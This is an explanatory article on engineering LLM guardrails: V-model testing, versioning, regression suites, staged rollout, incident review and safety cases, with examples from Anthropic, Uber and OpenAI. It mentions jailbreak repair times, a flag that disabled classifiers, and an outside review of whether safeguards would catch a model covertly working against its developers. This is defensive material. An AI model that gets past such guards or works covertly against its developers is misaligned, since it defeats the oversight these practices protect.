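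Given these times, an immediate fix is unrealistic if it requires retraining, though CNAS faults Anthropic for not providing one. Only three days passed between the launch and the order. A temporary block could have been ready sooner, but it would have caused more false blocks. Anthropic could also have withdrawn the model at any time. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It sets no deadline for the permanent repair.

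Repair time also limits how often a guard can fail before users are exposed too much of the time. If a new public jailbreak appears every $T$ days and each takes $r$ days to repair, with no overlap, a working jailbreak is available for a fraction $r/T$ of the time. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each repair takes five days, meeting that expectation allows at most one new jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. If each takes 18 days, it allows at most one every 90 to 180 days.

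## Which software-engineering practices carry over to guardrails

A team can repair a guard safely only if it has tests and records from before the failure. Engineers who write software for cars and aircraft have kept such records for decades, and Dong and colleagues argue that guardrail developers should follow their example. They suggest the standards ISO 26262, for road vehicles, and DO-178, for aircraft software, as models.

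Dong and colleagues reviewed three open toolkits for building guards: Llama Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo and Guardrails AI. They found basic infrastructure, such as languages for writing rules, but no thorough study of how to turn it into a satisfactory guard. They also object that developers set thresholds on toxicity scores without valid justification. They draw on the experience of other industries and don't test whether a more formal process produces better guards, so each practice has to be judged by which faults it can catch.

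### The V-model for one guard

Dong and colleagues suggest the V-model, which pairs each step of development with a test. The steps run down the left side of the V, from what people need to the smallest component, and the tests run up the right side, from that component to the finished product. The team plans each test during the matching step, so it defines success before it has anything to test.

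Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a guard for its customer assistant. Its V might look like this:

| Step | What the team decides | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The assistant must not tell a customer what dose of a medicine to take. | Acceptance test: pharmacists who didn't write the policy use the finished product and judge whether the results are acceptable. |
| Requirements | The system lets through at most 5% of answers that name a dose, and blocks at most 0.5% of harmless exchanges about medicines. | System test: the team replays 300 new exchanges that name a dose, and 2,000 harmless ones, through the whole system. |
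| Design | A classifier reads the question and answer together, and the application holds the answer until it has a verdict. | Integration test: the team sends a known dose answer by every route and confirms that the application blocks and logs it. |
| Classifier | A model learns from examples that pharmacists labelled. | Component test: the team runs the classifier alone on labelled exchanges that it kept out of training. |

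The pairs help locate a fault. If the classifier passes its own test but the integration test fails, the fault is probably in the connection to the application. If all the lower tests pass but the pharmacists still reject the product, the policy is probably wrong. For example, they might find that the assistant won't repeat the dose printed on a customer's packet. The policy forbids repeating it, so the lower tests would count the block as correct.

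The percentages in the requirements need a justification too. Suppose candidate guard A misses 5% of dose answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless exchanges, guard B misses 3% and blocks 0.9%, and guard C misses 6% and blocks 0.7%. The team can discard C because A is better on both measures. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure. Dong and colleagues recommend this method for conflicting requirements, but the choice between A and B still depends on how the pharmacy weighs a dangerous answer against an unhelpful one. They want experts from several disciplines to settle such questions for each product.

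### Tracing tests to rules and keeping versions

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Uber uses many of these practices for the guard on its customer-facing agents. Each agent has its own written policy, which lists what users may ask, what the agent may answer and what the guard should block. One language model reads the relevant lists with each message and outputs "allow" or "block". Uber can therefore change an agent's policy by editing text, without retraining the model.

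Traceability means that every rule has an identifier, and every test and training example is tagged with the identifier of the rule it covers. If the pharmacy's policy has 40 rules, a quick search might find three with no tests. When the pharmacists reword a rule, the same identifiers point to the examples that may need relabeling.

Traceability shows a team which rules it forgot to test or train for, but not which harms the policy omits. Pal and colleagues labelled the messages in their benchmark, PAGE, using the same written list of permitted requests that the guard enforces, so any mistakes in the list also affect the benchmark.

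A team also needs to know which version of the guard made a decision. The verdict depends on the policy, the classifier's weights, the threshold and the software that prepares the text, so the team should store all of these under one version number, along with the training data. Then an engineer investigating a complaint from March can run the guard that was in use then, though they still have to judge whether it was right. A single version number also helps prevent mismatches, such as a new classifier running with the old classifier's threshold.

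When Uber prepares a version for release, its system copies the agent's lists into a snapshot. Later edits to the lists don't change the snapshot, so the version that reviewers approve is the version that runs. But the agents share one classifier, so replacing it could change verdicts for all of them even if every list stays the same. Uber would then need to rerun each agent's tests.

### Regression suites and reviewed configuration

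A regression suite is a collection of saved cases that engineers rerun after every change. Pal and colleagues describe three suites: one of clear cases that set a minimum standard, one of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and one of examples from live traffic. A new version must meet thresholds that Uber sets in advance for each suite.

They also keep related examples together to avoid testing on near-copies of what the developers have already seen. All messages from one attack campaign go either to the developers looking for improvements or to the test set.

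In ordinary software, a failed regression test usually means that a change broke something. Retraining a guard often corrects some mistakes and introduces others. Suppose the pharmacy's old guard makes 100 mistakes on 5,000 cases, and the new one corrects 50 of them but makes 40 new ones, for a total of 90. If the two guards were equally good, a difference of ten or more would still appear about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The team should read the 40 new mistakes before release, because one of them may be serious enough to justify rejecting the new version.

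A regression suite detects when a guardrail loses an ability, but only for the subjects and attacks the suite includes.

**Reviewing a change before release.** At Uber, an independent reviewer must approve each new policy before it goes live. A reviewer can catch a rule that is too broad, a mistyped threshold or an exemption with no end date. Uber distributes policies as configuration, separately from the software that runs the classifier. Pal and colleagues consider this separation essential because it lets them revise policies quickly without putting the shared software at risk.

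However, a reviewer can't predict a guard's behaviour just by reading the new text. When Pal and colleagues reworded the list of permitted requests, the guard's detection of out-of-scope requests on PAGE rose from 83.3% to 93.5% with the same classifier. A careless rewording might reduce detection by as much, so reviewers need the test results alongside the text.

Review also misses settings outside the configuration. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors because the contractors' requests carried the flag that disabled them, and a reviewer who read only the classifiers' configuration might not have discovered this.

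### How Uber measured its guard

Pal and colleagues report that false blocks are under 1% and false allows under 2% in production across a range of agents. These are the developers' own figures, given without a sample size or time period. Even if reviewers had found no false allows, they would have needed to check at least 149 exchanges that the guard should have blocked to be 95% confident that the false-allow rate was below 2%.

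Live traffic has no labels, so Pal and colleagues use a stronger language model as a judge. The judge reads the policy and the exchange and predicts whether the policy permits the exchange. The guard's decision is hidden from the judge so that it can't influence the prediction. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and the guard disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, which is better than treating the judge as always right.

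Misses that the guard and the judge share are still hard to find. Suppose 100,000 exchanges include 1,000 that the guard should block, and it misses 65 of them. The judge notices 15 of these misses, and reviewers confirm them. The other 50 are among the nearly 100,000 exchanges on which the judge and the guard agree. If reviewers read 500 of those at random, they have about a 78% chance of finding none of the 50. If they find none, they would report 15 misses among 950 known exchanges that the guard should block, or 1.6%, although the true miss rate is 6.5%.

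The production figures are also better than the guard's results on PAGE, where the best version overall wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and allowed 4.7% of those it should have blocked. In a separate comparison of models, the model Uber deployed approved 15% of generic adversarial queries. The production figures may be better because real users send easier requests. Many of the out-of-scope messages on PAGE are sensible requests meant for a different agent, such as asking a banking assistant to book a hotel.

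The two rates may also differ because they use different denominators. On PAGE, the false-allow rate is the number of misses divided by the number of messages the guard should have blocked, but Pal and colleagues don't specify a denominator for the production rate. If the guard should block 3% of traffic and misses half of that, the misses are 1.5% of all traffic, which would also be "below 2%".

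The production rates also seem to exclude prompts too long for the guard, which make up 2.1% of traffic. The system rejects these before the classifier reads them. If the users get no answer and most of these prompts are harmless, the rejections alone would put the false-block rate above 1%. If the application answers anyway, 2.1% of traffic goes unchecked.

The guard also doesn't inspect the actions an agent takes between receiving a message and sending its final response. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the guard fully protects against unauthorised tool use or attacks that develop over several messages.

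### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gradually exposes a new version to real traffic. Uber starts with a shadow deployment on a sample of traffic, then lets the new version enforce its decisions on a limited scale before making it the active version. The shadow deployment shows changes in the number of flags, as Anthropic's did, and the limited release can also show how users react to being blocked.

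Suppose the service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day releases a faulty guard that blocks 0.5% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.05%. If the service releases it to everyone, the guard will block about 5,000 harmless exchanges on the first day instead of 500. If the service first tries it on 1% of traffic, the guard will block only about 50 harmless exchanges of that traffic instead of the usual five, enough to reveal the problem within a day.

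A limited release is much less useful for finding misses. If the whole service has 20 harmful exchanges a day, a random 1% of traffic would contain one every five days on average. The new guard could miss every harmful exchange in a week-long trial without the team noticing. The team has to test for misses separately, with labelled examples and red-teaming.

Rollback means restoring the previous version after a bad release. It limits how long faults last, though it doesn't find them. Pal and colleagues keep the last active snapshot for this purpose, so the team doesn't have to write a correction under pressure.

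Rolling back a guard can also restore an old vulnerability. If Anthropic had withdrawn its June 2026 cyber classifier because of the extra false blocks on routine coding, it would have allowed the technique the classifier was built to stop to work again. The old version may also not suit the current system, for example if it uses a probe trained on an earlier version of the guarded model. A team should therefore test the rollback procedure in advance and have a temporary block ready for any serious weakness the old guard would reopen.

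### Review after an incident

After a failure, the team should establish where the fault entered and which earlier check could have caught it. They can then repair the fault and add that check. For the pharmacy guard that blocks the dose printed on a customer's packet, the repair is a new rule, and the added check might be for pharmacists to read sample conversations before the team trains the classifier.

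At Uber, developers or security analysts review misclassified exchanges to check whether users' needs, the product or the attacks have changed. If the guard blocked a harmless request, the list of permitted requests may be too narrow, while a new attack may call for another blocked category. Software groups the errors and drafts changes to the policy, but it can't alter the labels, approve its own proposals or change the live version. Pal and colleagues also limit how many examples can come from one source, which makes it harder for a single user to influence the policy by flooding the system with messages.

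A review can prevent a failure from happening again, but only after someone notices the failure. Teams therefore also need the route inventories and drift alarms described earlier.

### Stage gates and safety cases

A stage gate is a point that a project cannot pass until someone approves the evidence for the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. Models begin in research, inside sandboxes that restrict what they can reach, then go to OpenAI's employees for practical work, and finally to outside users.

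At each stage, OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards to determine whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It requires a safety review before the model can advance. Repeating the evaluation matters because a guard that works at one stage may not be adequate for the next. For example, a monitor that is good enough for a model in a sealed sandbox may not be enough once employees connect that model to their email.

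Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Models that reach the "High" capability level need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. These rules may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

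A gate can stop a model from reaching more people before its guards are ready. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. But a gate depends on the evidence reviewers receive, and it can't catch faults introduced after approval. The company's leaders also make the final decision, and they presumably want the model released.

**Safety cases.** A safety case organises the evidence for deciding whether a guard is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Its guidelines are for training runs, but developers can make the same kind of argument for a guard.

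Suppose the pharmacy claims that at most 10% of answers that name a dose will reach customers. Its argument has two parts:

1. The guard examines at least 98% of those answers. The evidence is a list of routes and a month of test requests.
2. The guard misses at most 5% of the answers it examines. The evidence is the system test.

If the guard examines at least 98% of the answers and catches at least 95% of those it examines, it catches at least $0.98\times0.95=93.1\%$ of them, so at most 6.9% reach customers and the claim holds. If a reviewer then discovers an unlisted route that carries 10% of those answers past the guard, the guard catches at most 90% even if it makes no mistakes, and only 85.5% if it misses 5% of what it examines. The claim fails, although nobody has found anything wrong with the classifier. If each of the two parts of the argument has a 5% chance of being false, the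 chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%.

Such dependencies are easier to find in a written argument than in a folder of test results. Dong and colleagues also recommend safety arguments for this reason, and because the arguments help developers explain their reasoning to others. A safety case can still omit a risk that its writers didn't consider. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

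Developers who write their own safety cases can also choose favourable evidence, so independent review is important. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was covertly working against its developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. The reports aren't out yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

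### Where guards differ from other software

Much of a guard is ordinary software, so the code that routes messages, stores versions and handles timeouts can use the same engineering practices as any other program. Uber, for example, requires the guard to respond within 100 milliseconds in 90% of cases. In a load test on one processor, 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds at up to 50 requests a second. The test timed only the model call, but it was a straightforward check of a precise requirement. Ordinary engineering practices are harder to apply to the policy and the classifier.

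**Guardrails have no complete specification.** A policy can't list every harmful exchange, and even experts disagree about some of the cases it does cover. An engineer, by contrast, can specify the exact speed at which a warning light should come on. But engineers might reply that aviation lacks a complete description of the world too. Engine makers can't test every possible bird strike, so they choose demanding conditions, define what the engine must withstand, and fire birds into it while it runs.

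A guard's developers can do something similar by restricting what the product may be used for. On the PAGE benchmark, a guard with only a list of forbidden requests detected 14.5% of out-of-scope requests, while one with a list of permitted requests detected 83.3%. Pal and colleagues raised this to 93.5% by rewording the list after studying the guard's errors on the same benchmark, though they also report a check on separate data. A list of permitted requests suits a banking assistant better than a general chatbot, whose users may legitimately ask about almost anything.

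Editing a written policy avoids the side effects of retraining, but changing one rule can still affect verdicts elsewhere. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their refined list of permitted ones, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the rate of wrongful blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Changes to ordinary software also have unexpected side effects, which is partly why engineers run regression tests. These tests matter even more for a guardrail because engineers can't predict the effects of a change by reading a classifier's weights.

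Attackers can study a guardrail's responses and adapt to them. Car and aircraft engineering offers limited help with this because hazards such as storms don't adapt, but security engineers have always worked against people who do. Their practices of inviting reports of weaknesses, issuing updates and planning for defences to fail carry over well to guardrails. Repairs are less certain, because a programmer who removes a flaw can often stop the original attack completely, while retraining a guardrail may only make that attack less likely to succeed.

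**Statistical tests.** Unlike a calculator, which fails its test if it gets 2 + 2 wrong, a guard can miss a harmful exchange and still meet its requirement. The pharmacy's requirement allows a miss rate of up to 5%. To be 95% confident that the guard meets it, the team can accept at most eight misses in a test on 300 dose answers. A guard with a true miss rate of 3% meets the requirement but would fail this test about 55% of the time. A larger test would reduce that chance but wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

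Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't observe such a rate directly, so they combine the failure rates of separate parts and look for common causes that could make several fail together. This calculation is harder for guards, because their layers often miss the same exchanges and an attacker can look for those exchanges.

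Dong and colleagues recommend tests that give statistical guarantees. They cite a scale that rates the strength of verification methods from 0 to 10. Commonly used attacks rate 1, some systematic testing methods 5 or 6, and methods with statistical guarantees between 7 and 9. Even a strong guarantee covers only the input changes that the method considers, so it may not cover an attack that rewrites the whole request.

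### Standards and laws

The two standards that Dong and colleagues cite were written for vehicles and aircraft, so a chatbot's operator can borrow from them but can't treat them as rules for guards. The requirements from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 that Batzolis and colleagues mapped are more relevant. Versioned policies and saved test results would supply some of the evidence these requirements call for, if that evidence also covers guards.

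The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act. Unlike OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power, so a pharmacy that puts a guard around another company's model shouldn't assume it has the same duties. OpenAI's account of its own compliance also doesn't establish that the California act or the EU code requires a particular practice, such as a regression suite or a rollback plan for guards.

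The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* is older, non-binding guidance for AI companies. It describes companies committing in advance to specific protections at each level of risk, and preparing to pause development or deployment if those protections aren't in place. A company that followed it would need a stage gate for its guards.
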